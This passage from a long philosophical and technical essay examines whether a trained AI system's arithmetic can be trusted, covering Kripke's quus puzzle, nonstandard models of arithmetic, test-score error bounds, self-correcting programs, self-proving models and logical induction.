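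Some of the behaviour Tanswell and Berg cite comes from older systems, and they acknowledge that newer ones do much better. GPT-3.5 could not reliably calculate with numbers of more than three digits, and early systems could prove that √2 is irrational but often failed to prove the same of √3 or √8.

Their reply about people has a deeper difficulty, because it relies partly on a track record. If long experience showing that people's deviations are rare and correctable can justify trusting them, similar experience could count in favour of an AI system. Past reliability doesn't guarantee future reliability in either case. The remaining difference is that people's shared biology gives a reason, apart from the record, to expect them to continue a pattern in the same way. Training on human writing gives a language model some share in human culture, but it is hard to say how much that helps with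 a sum unlike any in its training text.

### Distinguishing slips from deviant rules

People who understand addition still make mistakes in long sums, so a wrong answer does not show that someone has the wrong rule. Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*, argue that a system that has learned a rule should get gradually worse as problems grow, whereas one that has learned only regularities of its training data may fail abruptly. They report that models trained on addition were almost perfect at the lengths seen in training, but their accuracy collapsed at greater lengths.

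Barman and colleagues also gave existing open models an explicit rule for adding column by column and asked them to write out every step for 100 pairs of numbers at each length. Qwen3-32B got 90% of the five-digit sums right and 39% of the 35-digit sums. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct fell from 82% to 0%.

If a system has the same small chance of a slip in each column, and the slips are independent, then a 35-digit sum is like seven five-digit sums in a row. Qwen's expected accuracy would be 0.9<sup>7</sup>, or about 48%, which is not far from its score of 39% given only 100 problems, so ordinary slips could explain its decline. Llama's expected accuracy would be 0.82<sup>7</sup>, or about 25%, so on these assumptions ordinary slips could not explain its score of zero.

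A correct sum does not show that a system used the rule for addition. Of Qwen's 90 correct five-digit sums, only 24 came with a correct sequence of written steps.

Kripke argued that a finite record is compatible with both plus and quus, which does not imply that a system will fail. Barman and colleagues therefore overstate the case when they describe the collapse on long sums as what the plus/quus problem predicts. The failures do support Tanswell and Berg's targeted claim that deviation is a practical risk, but only for the kind of system tested. These were open models with at most 70 billion parameters, well behind the strongest systems of late 2026.

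### Numbers beyond the ordinary ones

Suppose that a system gets every sum right, whatever the length, and accepts all the Peano axioms. A result from logic shows that accepting the axioms does not by itself guarantee that the system is talking about the ordinary whole numbers.

The result concerns first-order logic, in which "every" and "some" range over individual objects, here numbers, and not over sets of them. Take the first-order Peano axioms and add a new name, c, together with an endless list of extra sentences: c > 0, c > 1, c > 2, and so on, one for each ordinary number. A structure that satisfies the whole list must exist, for the following reasons:

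1. Pick any finite part of the list. It contains only finitely many sentences about c. If the strongest is c > 1,000, let c be 1,001, and the ordinary numbers satisfy everything in that part.
2. No contradiction can therefore follow from any finite part of the list.
3. A formal proof has finitely many lines, so a proof of a contradiction from the whole list would use only a finite part of it. Hence the whole list is consistent.
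4. By Gödel's completeness theorem, which is separate from his incompleteness theorems, every consistent set of first-order sentences has a model. In a model of this list, c is larger than 0, 1, 2 and every other ordinary number.

Logicians call the general principle compactness: if every finite part of a list of first-order sentences has a model, so does the whole list.

The resulting structure is a nonstandard model of arithmetic. It begins with 0, 1, 2 and so on, and c comes after all of these. The axioms imply that every number except 0 has a predecessor, so c − 1 exists. It is also larger than every ordinary number. If it were 1,000, for example, c would be 1,001, which contradicts c > 1,001. The same argument applies to c − 2, c − 3 and so on, so there is no smallest extra number. The axioms also imply that every number is even or odd, so either c or c − 1 is even, and half of it is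 also larger than every ordinary number.

First-order induction does not rule out the nonstandard number c, because it covers only properties that a formula in the language of arithmetic can express. Zero is an ordinary number, and n + 1 is ordinary whenever n is, so if a formula picked out exactly the ordinary numbers in a nonstandard model, induction would imply that every number in the model is ordinary. The model contains c, so no such formula exists.

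### Where the readings can disagree

The rules of proof preserve truth, so every theorem of Peano arithmetic is true in every model of its axioms. Every correct sum of ordinary numbers, such as 48 + 76 = 124, is a theorem. A system whose words described a nonstandard model would therefore never reveal this by getting a sum wrong. *The Philosophical Significance of Tennenbaum's Theorem* (Button and Smith 2012) contrasts this with Kripke's case, in which someone who means quus will eventually assert a false equation.

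If a sentence is true in one model of the axioms and false in another, the axioms can neither prove nor disprove it. Conversely, by the completeness theorem, any sentence the axioms leave undecided is true in some model and false in another.

The consistency of arithmetic is an example. Logicians can assign a number to each formal proof and then express consistency as "no number codes a proof of a contradiction". If the Peano axioms are consistent, they cannot prove this sentence, so it is false in some model of the axioms. That model contains an element that satisfies the formula for coding a proof of a contradiction. The element must be one of the extra ones, and it does not correspond to any proof that someone could write down and check.

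Goldbach's conjecture may behave the same way. If it is false, the axioms disprove it, so it is false in every model. If the axioms prove it, it is true in every model. But if it is true of the ordinary numbers and unprovable from these axioms, some nonstandard model contains an even element that is not the sum of two of that model's primes. A system that meant that model by "number" could then deny the conjecture without saying anything false in its own terms.

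Even this kind of disagreement is not inevitable. The construction also works if one replaces the Peano axioms with every sentence that is true of the ordinary numbers. The resulting structure contains extra numbers but agrees with the standard model on every sentence of first-order arithmetic. A system that meant this structure would be describing something different from the ordinary numbers, but every arithmetical sentence it asserted would have the truth value that mathematicians intend.

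### Putnam's argument

Hilary Putnam used results of this kind, chiefly the Löwenheim–Skolem theorem, to argue that people's use of mathematical language does not fix what that language is about. *Structure and Categoricity* (Button and Walsh 2015) explains that, by this theorem, any countable first-order theory with an infinite model has models of every infinite size, so no such theory can single out one structure. Something besides the theory would have to make the standard model the intended one. Putnam replied that any account of what does this would itself be a theory with many models. Philosophers call this reply the "just more theory" manoeuvre.

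Button and Walsh discuss Putnam's example of a reinterpretation that swaps cats with cherries, so that "cat" refers to cherries. The natural objection is that cats, not cherries, cause people to use the word "cat". Putnam can reply by reinterpreting "cause" as well. This reply is unconvincing for everyday words, because if causation does in fact connect "cat" to cats, the reinterpretation is a mistake. There is no comparable objection for "27", because the number 27 does not cause anyone to say anything.

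In *Internalism and the Determinacy of Mathematics*, Picollo and Waxman (2023) restate the problem for anyone who rejects a special faculty of mathematical intuition. On this view, mathematical meaning has to come from the theories people accept and the proofs they can give. A computer could list the axioms of any such theory and check any such proof. Applying these limits to people depends on a contested view of the mind, but they apply much more directly to an AI system because it is a computer program.

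### Dedekind and Tennenbaum

One response is to use a stronger logic. Second-order logic has quantifiers that range over sets of numbers, so it can state induction as a single axiom, which says that any set that contains 0, and contains n + 1 whenever it contains n, contains every number. No nonstandard model can satisfy this axiom. The ordinary numbers in such a model form a set that contains 0 and the successor of each of its members, but the model also has elements outside that set. Richard Dedekind proved in 1888 that all models of second-order arithmetic have the same structure, a property called categoricity.

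Dedekind's theorem depends on "any set" covering every possible collection of numbers. Under Leon Henkin's alternative interpretation, "any set" may cover fewer collections. If the set of ordinary numbers is not among them, the argument against c fails. Picollo and Waxman point out that no acceptable system of proof can exclude Henkin's interpretations. Defining "every possible collection" in set theory does not solve the problem, because set theory also has nonstandard models. So the theorem shows that a system means the ordinary numbers only on the assumption that the system means every possible collection by "any set", which is no easier to establish.

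A newer version of the theorem, associated with Charles Parsons, does not refer to models. Its claim that any two number structures match is stated and proved within second-order logic. Suppose a person and an AI system each have their own word for "number". We pair the person's zero with the system's zero, and whenever two numbers are paired, we pair their successors too. The person's induction axiom implies that each of the person's numbers has a partner, and the system's axiom implies the same for the system's numbers. This works only if each side applies induction to properties that the other side's words express.

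Picollo and Waxman think that this approach arguably explains how people pick out a unique structure, but not why every arithmetical statement is definitely true or false. *Satisfaction is not absolute* (2013) supports this distinction by showing that two models of set theory can contain exactly the same natural numbers, with the same addition and multiplication, and still disagree about whether some arithmetical sentence is true of them. However, the models must agree on every sentence of ordinary finite length, so nobody could write out the disputed sentence.

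Tennenbaum's theorem, from 1959, looks better suited to machines. *An Analysis of Tennenbaum's Theorem in Constructive Type Theory* (Hermes and Kirst, 2024) describes the standard model as "the only countable model" of Peano arithmetic "with computable arithmetical operations". This means no program can compute addition for all the numbers in a countable nonstandard model, which include extra numbers beyond the standard ones. An AI system does compute sums, so it seems that its numbers must be the standard ones.

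Button and Smith accept the theorem but think it cannot help anyone who has this doubt. A function is computable if a computer could find each value in some finite number of steps. To understand that definition, one must already know which numbers are finite, which is what the doubt is about. They compare the theorem with a much easier one, which says that a model is standard if each of its numbers has only finitely many predecessors. Nobody thinks this easier theorem explains how people grasp the standard model, because understanding "finitely" already requires that grasp.

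Some defenders of the Tennenbaum argument appeal to practical ability instead of a theoretical definition. Button and Smith reply that actual people calculate only with fairly small numbers, and that what they could do "in principle" means what they could do in any finite number of steps. The same reply applies to a network, which can process only a limited number of digits at once. Saying that it computes addition on an infinite domain extends its behaviour beyond anything it will ever do, and the quus example shows that there is more than one way to extend it.

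Button and Smith doubt that the original problem is genuine. A sceptic who says that the Peano axioms have many models relies on a mathematical theory of models and treats that theory as meaningful. Button and Walsh report a similar objection, that a formula is a *finite* string of symbols, so anyone who uses first-order logic to question the idea of "finite" undermines their own argument. A careful sceptic can avoid this by arguing only that those who believe in the standard model cannot explain how they refer to it. That challenge applies to people at least as much as to machines, so it gives no special reason to distrust an AI system's arithmetic.

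### Inherited reference

If people can refer to the ordinary numbers, perhaps an AI system can acquire the ability from them. Koch's *Babbling Stochastic Parrots* defends this kind of view about names. For example, suppose Martha first hears of Barack Obama from a conspiracy theorist, who tells her that he was not born in the United States. The only thing she has heard about him is false, yet when she repeats it she is talking about Obama. According to Kripke's account of names, which is independent of his work on quus, she can do this because a chain of speakers connects her use of the name to him.

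Kripke thought that a new speaker must intend to use a name as others do. Koch assumes that language models have no intentions, and argues that they do not need any. According to Koch, the intention matters because it keeps later uses of a name continuous with earlier ones, and training does the same for a language model by making it use words as they are used in its training text. Koch extends the argument to words such as "water" and "gold", whose meaning depends on samples of a substance.

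Koch does not discuss number words, and they fit the account less well. Nobody can point to a sample of 27, and if people fixed the meaning of "number" with a description, such as the Peano axioms, Putnam's problem applies to the description. But a system that borrows people's number words could still inherit their connection to the ordinary numbers, whatever that connection is, even if nobody solves Putnam's problem. Nonstandard readings would then be no more of a problem for the system than for the people it learned from.

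Inheriting meaning helps much less with the quus problem. If a system's "+" has the ordinary meaning, then "68 + 57 = 5" is a false statement about addition, not a true one about quus. But the system may still produce it, just as Martha successfully refers to Obama but says something false about him.

### Simplicity and calculators

Quus looks like addition with a pointless exception, and a learner that prefers simple functions would avoid it. Kripke asks what fact makes it true that a speaker meant one function rather than another, and he rejects simplicity as an answer because it can only help someone choose between hypotheses about what the speaker meant. Simplicity is a much better reply to Tanswell and Berg, whose argument concerns evidence. If training favours simple functions, a long record of correct sums makes addition more probable than any function with an arbitrary exception,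 though not certain.

Whether a preference for simplicity leads a network to the right rule depends on what is simple for that network. The appearance rule for primes is simpler than full trial division, but it wrongly classifies 91 as prime. A procedure that handles 20 digits and ignores the rest may be easier for a network to learn than one that works at any length. Barman and colleagues tried six published ways of biasing models towards general rules for arithmetic. Many of them extended the range of lengths the models could handle, some considerably, but none stopped accuracy from collapsing beyond that range. Researchers can get more direct evidence of what a network learned by looking inside it than by relying on a general preference for simplicity.

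An AI system can also avoid the problem by sending sums to a calculator or writing a short program. People can read the program, and because column addition applies the same small rule to every digit, a programmer can prove that it works for any numbers that fit in memory. Doubting what the programming language's own symbols mean would be general scepticism again, not a doubt about trained systems.

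But the calculator guarantees less than it seems to. Tanswell and Berg note that the system still has to send the right query and report the result correctly, and it could deviate at either step. Calculators can also give wrong answers. When Tanswell and Berg were writing, Google's gave 0 for 999,999,999,999,999 − 999,999,999,999,998 because of the way it stored large numbers. A calculator also doesn't exclude nonstandard models, since it settles only particular sums, which have the same answers in all of them.

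### Correction by a community

Kripke's response to the sceptic, which he attributes to Wittgenstein, gives up the search for a fact about the individual that determines what they mean. Other people are entitled to say that someone means addition by "plus" if that person's answers agree with theirs in enough cases. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) uses this idea to argue that matching output is not enough for a machine to follow the rule of addition. On this account, following a rule requires taking part in a practice where others can evaluate, correct and justify what one does.

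Barman and colleagues see the same gap between people and language models. Other people who use the language can correct a speaker, while a test only compares a model's answers with a benchmark, which is a fixed record of past judgements. Over a system's whole history, however, people correct it too. Developers reward correct answers during training, and users point out mistakes in conversation. Koch notes that users' messages do not become training data for most chatbots, so a user's correction may affect only that conversation. Developers can still use known errors when they train the next version.

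Correcting a system's answers might be enough to settle what its words mean, but it can't show that the next answer will be right, because people can correct only the answers they check. As Barman and colleagues put it, a practice determines which answers count as correct but does not explain what ability produces them.

### Which claims each doubt affects

Deviant functions could affect any claim that a system makes without outside checking, including simple sums. Nonstandard readings matter only for the truth of claims that the axioms leave undecided:

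| Claim | Could a deviant function lead the system astray? | Could its truth value depend on the model of Peano arithmetic? |
|---|---|---|
| 48 + 76 = 124 | Yes, but anyone can check | No |
| The sum of two 30-digit numbers | Yes, especially beyond tested lengths | No |
| x + y = y + x for all numbers | Yes, when the system applies it | No, because the axioms prove it |
| Goldbach's conjecture | Yes | Only if the axioms leave it undecided |
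| The Peano axioms are consistent | Yes | Yes, if they are in fact consistent |

The third row needs some care because a system may correctly assert the general law and still give different totals for x + y and y + x when the numbers are long.

Stronger axioms settle some claims that weaker ones leave undecided. Set theory proves that the Peano axioms are consistent, so that claim holds in every model of set theory. But if set theory is consistent, Gödel's theorem implies that it leaves other arithmetical sentences undecided, including the one that expresses its own consistency.

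A formal proof of Goldbach's conjecture from the Peano axioms would remove both doubts about that claim, provided that the formal statement correctly expressed the conjecture. A proof checker would test each step without relying on what the AI system had learned to do with "plus", and the proof would show that the conjecture holds in every model of those axioms, standard or not.

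## What can be proved about a learned system's error rate

A formal proof settles one claim at a time. Someone who takes many answers from an AI system, most of them without proofs, also needs to know how often the system is wrong. Logicians showed in the 1930s that no computer program can answer every arithmetical question correctly.

### Why a reliable system must sometimes abstain

Take any program, A, that reads a sentence of arithmetic and outputs "true", "false" or "don't know". Gödel's methods make it possible to number sentences and to describe a program's behaviour using only whole numbers, addition and multiplication. With them, a logician can write a sentence G that is true exactly when A does not output "true" for G. There are three possibilities:

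- If A outputs "true", then G is false and A is wrong.
- If A outputs "false", then it has not output "true", so G is true and A is wrong.
- If A outputs "don't know", or never finishes, then G is true and A has made no mistake.

So A can avoid an error about G only by not answering. In the mid-1930s, Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proved the related result that no program can decide, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Alfred Tarski showed that no formula of arithmetic picks out exactly the true sentences of arithmetic. A program that answered every question correctly would provide such a formula, because a formula can describe when the program outputs "true", so no such program exists.

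Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, apply the argument to AI systems that may abstain. In the simplest version, a short program queries the AI system about whether the program itself will eventually stop. If the system answers yes, the program runs forever; otherwise it stops at once. A system that is never wrong cannot answer yes, so the program stops. Anyone who assumes the system is never wrong can therefore prove an answer that the system can never give. Panigrahy and Sharan conclude that a system cannot at once be free of errors, trusted to be free of errors, and able to solve every problem its users can provably solve. They prove a similar result for calibrated systems, which give probabilities instead of verdicts.

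This limitation is narrow because the unsolvable problem is built around one particular system, and a different system could solve it. The users' proof also depends on their trust that the system makes no mistakes, and if it does make mistakes, they have proved nothing. Panigrahy and Sharan distinguish their result from the disputed argument of John Lucas and Roger Penrose that human mathematicians can outdo any machine.

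Abstaining also matters for a system that gives the same answer however someone words the question. In *On the consistent reasoning paradox of intelligence and optimal trust in AI* (2024), Bastounis and colleagues prove that if a program's correct answers carry over to every equivalent wording and the program always answers, it is wrong infinitely often on certain classes of problems, including one within basic arithmetic. Their remedy is a function that makes the program output "I don't know" for some questions. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) endorses the remedy but does not claim that current language models are consistent enough for the theorem to apply.

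None of these theorems gives an error rate. For any finite list of questions, a program can answer all of them correctly by storing the answers. The theorems therefore cannot show that a system must fail on a particular exam, or on sums of 30-digit numbers. They do show that an error rate means little unless we also know what share of questions the system answers, because a system that always abstains is never wrong.

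### What a perfect test score shows

Suppose a system answers n test questions without a mistake. If its true error rate is p and the questions are independent, the chance of a perfect score is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. To find the largest error rate reasonably compatible with this result, statisticians set that chance to 5% and solve for p. For large n the solution is about 3/n, because −ln 0.05 is about 3. With 1,000 questions, the 95% upper bound on the error rate is about 0.3%.

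*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* traces this "rule of three" to a 1983 paper by the statistician Hanley, about medical complications that had not occurred in any of n patients. A surgeon with no deaths in 30 operations can rule out only death rates above roughly 10%. By the same rule, showing that a system errs less than once in a million questions would take about three million questions with no mistakes.

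The probability that the error rate is below 0.3% depends on what one thought before the test, which statisticians express as a prior distribution, so the bound does not mean that this probability is 95%. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, point out that even priors meant to be neutral can lead to conflicting conclusions. For example, if every error rate from 0 to 100% is equally likely beforehand, 1,000 correct answers give a bound of about 0.3%. The Jeffreys prior, another standard choice, gives about 0.19%. Winkler and colleagues recommend building background knowledge into the prior.

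They also warn that using an upper bound in later calculations to be cautious may backfire. After the system has answered 1,000 questions perfectly, someone who treated the 0.3% upper bound as its actual error rate would give it only a 5% chance of doing so again.

### Errors over many steps

Even an error rate well below the bound can make a long proof unreliable. Suppose each step of a 5,000-step proof has an independent 0.1% chance of being wrong. The chance that every step is right is 0.999<sup>5,000</sup>, or about 0.7%. Yet a system with this error rate would get a perfect score on a 1,000-question test about 37% of the time.

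*When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) gives the general rule that if each of N steps fails independently with probability ε, the chance of no failures is (1 − ε)<sup>N</sup>, which is at most e<sup>−εN</sup>. A proof as long as Alpöge's, which has 17 million lines, would have an even chance of being free of errors only if the error rate were about 4 per 100 million lines. Lean checks every line, so such an estimate is unnecessary. A faulty proof can also have a true conclusion, and someone may be able to repair the proof.

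Real errors are seldom independent or evenly spread, and an average rate of 0.1% is compatible with very different outcomes:

| How the errors fall in 5,000-step proofs | Share of proofs without an error |
|---|---|
| Every step has an independent 0.1% chance of error | 0.7% |
| Each proof has ten hard steps with a 50% chance of error, and no other step fails | 0.1% |
| One proof in ten has a 1% error rate per step, and the others have no errors | 90% |

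Some evidence supports uneven errors of both kinds. *LEAD* (2026) found that language models' errors on long puzzles were concentrated on a few hard steps. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of AI systems that carry out long tasks, describes outcomes as either fine or catastrophically derailed, and treats independent errors as a useful baseline but not an established law. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) points out that models may also notice and correct a mistake, but *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports that AI agents rarely caught their own errors in 2,518 recorded runs.

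Repeating each step can help a great deal. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. Their program asked a language model for one move at a time and repeated the question until one answer was k votes ahead of every other. If the model is right with probability p and there is only one wrong alternative, the correct answer wins with probability

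p<sup>k</sup> / (p<sup>k</sup> + (1 − p)<sup>k</sup>).

The system completed more than a million steps without an error. For the 5,000-step proof, requiring a lead of two votes would reduce the error rate per step from one in a thousand to about one in a million. This would raise the chance of an error-free proof from 0.7% to 99.5%.

This calculation requires the votes to be independent and the correct answer to be more likely than any wrong one. Meyerson and colleagues discarded badly formatted answers partly because bad formatting might signal errors that several votes would share. Voting cannot correct a wrong rule that every vote shares, such as the appearance rule for primes. Original proofs are also harder to divide into steps than the Towers of Hanoi, where each step is a single move and the correct move is easy to define.

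### What the sampling bound assumes

The 3/n bound holds only if the test questions are a random sample of the questions people will ask. Grote, Genin and Sullivan, in *Reliability in Machine Learning*, explain that statistical learning theory gives no guarantee once a model is used on questions from a different distribution. If a system correctly adds 1,000 random pairs of numbers with up to 20 digits, the bound applies to sums of that kind. It does not cover sums of 35-digit numbers, and a deviant function that ignores every digit after the twentieth could get a perfect score on the test.

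Sampling evenly from a wider range does not solve the problem. About 90% of the whole numbers below 10<sup>30</sup> have exactly 30 digits, and only one in a thousand has 27 or fewer. A test with random pairs from this range would almost never include two short numbers, so its results would be weak evidence about the sums people usually do. Even when the test matches ordinary use, a system that gets one question in 10,000 wrong will still pass a 1,000-question test about 90% of the time. If a quus-like function's exceptions are rare enough, any test of practical length will usually miss them.

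The guarantee also requires that the developer not use the test to choose the system. Suppose a company builds 20 versions, each with a true error rate of 0.3%, and their errors are independent. Each version has a 5% chance of a perfect score on 1,000 questions, so there is a 64% chance that at least one gets it. If the company releases that version and reports the 0.3% bound with 95% confidence, that confidence is not justified. Grote and colleagues therefore say that a test set can give the standard guarantee only once.

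Statistical learning theory can also give guarantees from the training data alone, but only when the learner chooses from a sufficiently limited class of functions. Modern neural networks are usually too flexible for these results to be informative. Grote and colleagues note that a deep network can fit random noise perfectly in training and then fail on new examples. Some researchers instead derive guarantees from a particular network's weights.

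Sampling open problems can't measure a system's error rate on them, because nobody has the answers needed to mark the test. A test on solved problems supports a bound on the error rate for open ones only if the two groups are alike in the ways that affect the system's errors. This is doubtful, because open problems are often the ones that resisted familiar methods.

### Programs that test and correct themselves

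A user who knows only a bound on the average error rate can't be sure of any particular answer. For some functions, a program that is right on most inputs can be turned into one that is very likely to be right on every input. Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld (1993) developed the method for ordinary programs in *Self-testing/correcting with applications to numerical problems*. It uses only the program's answers, so it works with any system that computes the function, including a neural network.

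A function f is linear modulo n if f(x + y) = f(x) + f(y), where the numbers wrap round at n, as hours do on a clock. For example, f(x) could be the last two digits of 7x, with n = 100. Suppose a program P computes this function correctly for every number from 0 to 99 except 12, for which it always gives 5 instead of 84. Running P on 12 again would only repeat the error.

Instead, we can choose a number r at random and calculate P(12 + r) − P(r). If r = 30, then P(42) = 94 and P(30) = 10, so the difference is 84, which is correct. Of the 100 possible values of r, only 0 and 12 give a wrong answer, because only they use P(12).

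The same reasoning works for any input x. If r is equally likely to be any of the n numbers, so is x + r. When P is wrong on 1% of inputs, each of the two queries has a 1% chance of landing on one of them, so a trial fails at most 2% of the time. Taking a majority of three independent trials gives a wrong result only if at least two fail, which has a probability of at most

3 × 0.02² × 0.98 + 0.02³ ≈ 0.12%.

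Five trials reduce this to about 0.008%. These figures hold for every x, including inputs that P always gets wrong, so they do not depend on which questions users ask. A corrected answer therefore comes close to what philosophers call a safe belief, since the same method could not easily have given a false answer to any question in the range. A language model should receive each query in a fresh conversation, because if it could see both x + r and r, its errors might depend on the pair, and the 1% figure might no longer apply.

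Correction works only if P is already right on most inputs, and Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld also found a way to test this without knowing the correct answers. *A Guide to Self-Testing/Correcting Pairs* (Warmbrand, 2003) describes two parts of the test. One is the linear test, which picks random x and y and checks whether P(x + y) = P(x) + P(y). A program that nearly always passes agrees with some linear function on most inputs.

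That linear function need not be the intended one. A program that computes 9x instead of 7x passes every linear test, as does one that always outputs 0. If P gave 9x on most inputs and 7x on a few, self-correction would replace the few right answers with wrong ones. The neighbour test prevents this by checking whether P(z + 1) = P(z) + 7 for random z. A linear function is determined by how much it grows when its input grows by 1, so 7x passes and 9x always fails. The person who writes the test has to supply the number 7, which specifies the intended function.

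For multiplication modulo a number R, Warmbrand reports that about 6,900 linear tests and 190 neighbour tests are enough to accept a program that errs on at most one input in 864, and to reject one that errs on at least one in 16, with 99% confidence either way. Programs with error rates between these limits may pass or fail. Any program that errs on fewer than one input in 16 is good enough for the corrector, which splits both factors into random parts and adds up four products.

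The method needs an equation that links f(x) to the function's values at random points. For four decades, experts had to find these equations by hand, according to *Learning Randomized Reductions* (Erata, Paradise and colleagues, 2024). Their program, Bitween, searches for them automatically. It found equations for 43 of 80 scientific and machine-learning functions, and for 64 when a language model suggested which related points to try. One was the first known equation of this kind for the sigmoid, 1/(1 + e<sup>−x</sup>), which is common in neural networks.

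Many mathematical questions have no known equation of this kind. Goldbach's conjecture is a single statement, and averaging answers to randomly chosen variants of it would not show whether it is true.

### Models that prove each answer

We can also get a guarantee for a particular answer by making the system supply evidence that a simple program can check. Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues call such a model "self-proving" in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (2024). Their example is computing the greatest common divisor (GCD) of two numbers, which is the largest number that divides both.

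Suppose a model gives 53 as the GCD of 212 and 159, together with the multipliers 1 and −1. The verifier checks that 53 divides both 212 and 159, and that 1 × 212 + (−1) × 159 = 53. Any common divisor of 212 and 159 also divides the left-hand side of this equation, so it divides 53 and cannot be larger. The answer is therefore correct, however the model arrived at it. If the model had answered 1, which also divides both numbers, no pair of whole-number multipliers could have passed the second check, because every whole-number combination of 212 and 159 is a multiple of 53.

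This is a simple case of an interactive proof, in which a verifier may also put several rounds of questions to a prover. The verifier must have two properties:

- Completeness: some honest prover can always convince it of a correct answer.
- Soundness: no prover can convince it of a wrong answer with a probability above s, whatever the question and however powerful the prover.

For the GCD verifier, the soundness error s is 0. Soundness is a property of the verifier, so a person can prove it from the verifier's code without examining the model. Amit and colleagues separately measure how often the verifier accepts a model's answers, as an average over a stated range of questions.

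Researchers trained small language models (6.3 million parameters) to find the greatest common divisor (GCD) of pairs of numbers up to 10,000, then tested them on 1,000 new pairs. A model trained only on answers was almost always right but could not prove any of them. Other models learned from examples of accepted proofs, and one of these was then trained further with reinforcement learning, which rewarded it whenever the verifier accepted its proof. The most successful training examples also showed some of the intermediate steps of Euclid's algorithm, which finds the GCD and can also produce the two multipliers used in the proof.

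| Training | Correct answers | Answers with an accepted proof |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | Not applicable |
| Accepted proofs | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| Accepted proofs, then reinforcement learning | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Accepted proofs with intermediate steps | 98.6% | 96.0% |

Finding a proof was clearly harder than finding the answer. A model might well guess that the GCD of 46 and 39 is 1, but a proof requires multipliers such as −11 and 13. The reinforcement learning run also took more than a month on a single graphics card.

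A user who accepted only proved answers would have received answers to 96% of the questions from the last model, all of them correct. The user would have rejected its answers to the other 4%, although most of those were also correct. On much larger numbers, the model might prove far fewer answers, but the verifier would still reject every wrong one. A deviant function can therefore make the model less useful without causing the user to accept a false answer.

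Developers have since widely adopted reinforcement learning with rewards from a verifier. This training does not by itself provide the guarantee, which requires running the verifier on each answer the user receives. Amit and colleagues also needed a separate model for each kind of problem, and someone has to write a sound verifier for each kind. Proof assistants such as Lean can serve as a common verifier for many claims, if the system can find formal proofs of them.

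### Weaker verifiers

When nobody can write such a verifier, another language model might do the job. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) studies verifiers that learn their task. But *Trust but Verify* (2026) points out that a language model near the limits of its ability may reject valid arguments or miss flaws, so completeness and soundness are no longer guaranteed. Researchers then have to measure the verifier's error rate, and that measurement depends on the same sampling assumptions as any other test.

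A verifier can also use human judgement, but only sparingly. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, study computations that repeatedly consult an outside source, such as a human expert, whom the verifier can ask only a few times. They construct interactive proofs for robust computations, whose result stays the same even if a small fraction of the expert's answers change, so the verifier needs only spot checks. They also cite a proof that no such method works for every computation, because some results depend on every one of the expert's answers.

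A single wrong step can invalidate an ordinary mathematical proof. If one of a proof's 5,000 steps is wrong, a mathematician who checks 50 at random has a 1% chance of finding it. For a formal proof, where fixed rules replace the expert's judgment, the PCP theorem shows that the prover can rewrite the proof in a longer form that spreads the effect of any error widely. A few random checks are then very likely to detect the error.

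## Theories of rational confidence in unproved claims

People may ask an AI system how likely it is that a claim nobody has proved is true, and some answers are more reasonable than others. Checking a proof, in full or at random places, can't help here because there is no proof to check.

### Why ordinary probability is not enough

The digits of 1,000,000,000,039 show that it is not divisible by 2, 3 or 5. About 14% of the numbers near 10<sup>12</sup> that pass this test are prime, so 14% is a sensible confidence that this one is prime for someone who has checked nothing else. Dividing it by 7, 11 and 13 leaves a remainder each time, which raises the figure to about 19%. Dividing it by all 78,498 primes below one million would show for certain whether it is prime.

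Ordinary probability theory allows neither 14% nor 19%. It requires that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. A long calculation proves that 1,000,000,000,039 is prime, so given the axioms of arithmetic, "1 + 1 = 2" implies that it is prime. Anyone certain that 1 + 1 = 2 must then be certain that the number is prime, even before doing any division. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) makes the same point about a distant digit of π. The problem of logical uncertainty is to find better rules for someone who has not yet worked out what follows from what. *Math for AI safety* (2026) gives the example of a program that has to estimate what another program will do before it can prove anything about that program.

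The usual defence of the laws of probability treats confidence as a betting price. A confidence of 40% becomes a price of 40 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if the claim is true. Someone who sells tickets on both Goldbach's conjecture and its negation at that price takes in 80 cents and owes $1, whichever is true. A set of bets that guarantees a loss like this is called a Dutch book. Bruno de Finetti proved that prices allow no Dutch book exactly when they obey the laws of probability.

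However, a bettor who already knows that 1,000,000,000,039 is prime can buy that ticket for 14 cents and be sure to gain 86. One would have to know every theorem to be safe from every possible bettor. In 1967 Ian Hacking proposed relaxing the laws until someone has proved the relevant implication, but his proposal does not determine what the price should be in the meantime.

### Prices and traders

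Garrabrant and colleagues limit the bettors instead. They imagine a market that runs for ever, with these parts:

- A deductive process publishes a growing list of theorems. On day n, the list might contain every theorem of Peano arithmetic that has a proof of at most n characters.
- The market sets a price between 0 and 1 for every sentence each day. A share is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so the price serves as a confidence.
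- A trader is a program that decides each day how many shares to buy or sell, given all the prices so far. It is efficient if the time it needs on day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n.

Some shares never pay out, because the axioms neither prove nor disprove the sentence. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore value a trader's holdings under every assignment of "true" and "false" that fits the theorems published so far. A trader exploits the market if these values, over all days, never fall below some fixed amount but have no upper limit. The market is a logical inductor if no efficient trader exploits it.

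Suppose the market always prices the claim about 1,000,000,000,039 at 14 cents, and a trader buys one share a day. If the proof appears on day 100, the trader has risked about $14 by then and gains 86 cents on every later share, without limit. A logical inductor therefore cannot keep this price forever, but it may keep it until the proof arrives, because a trader can earn only a limited sum from a single temporary mistake.

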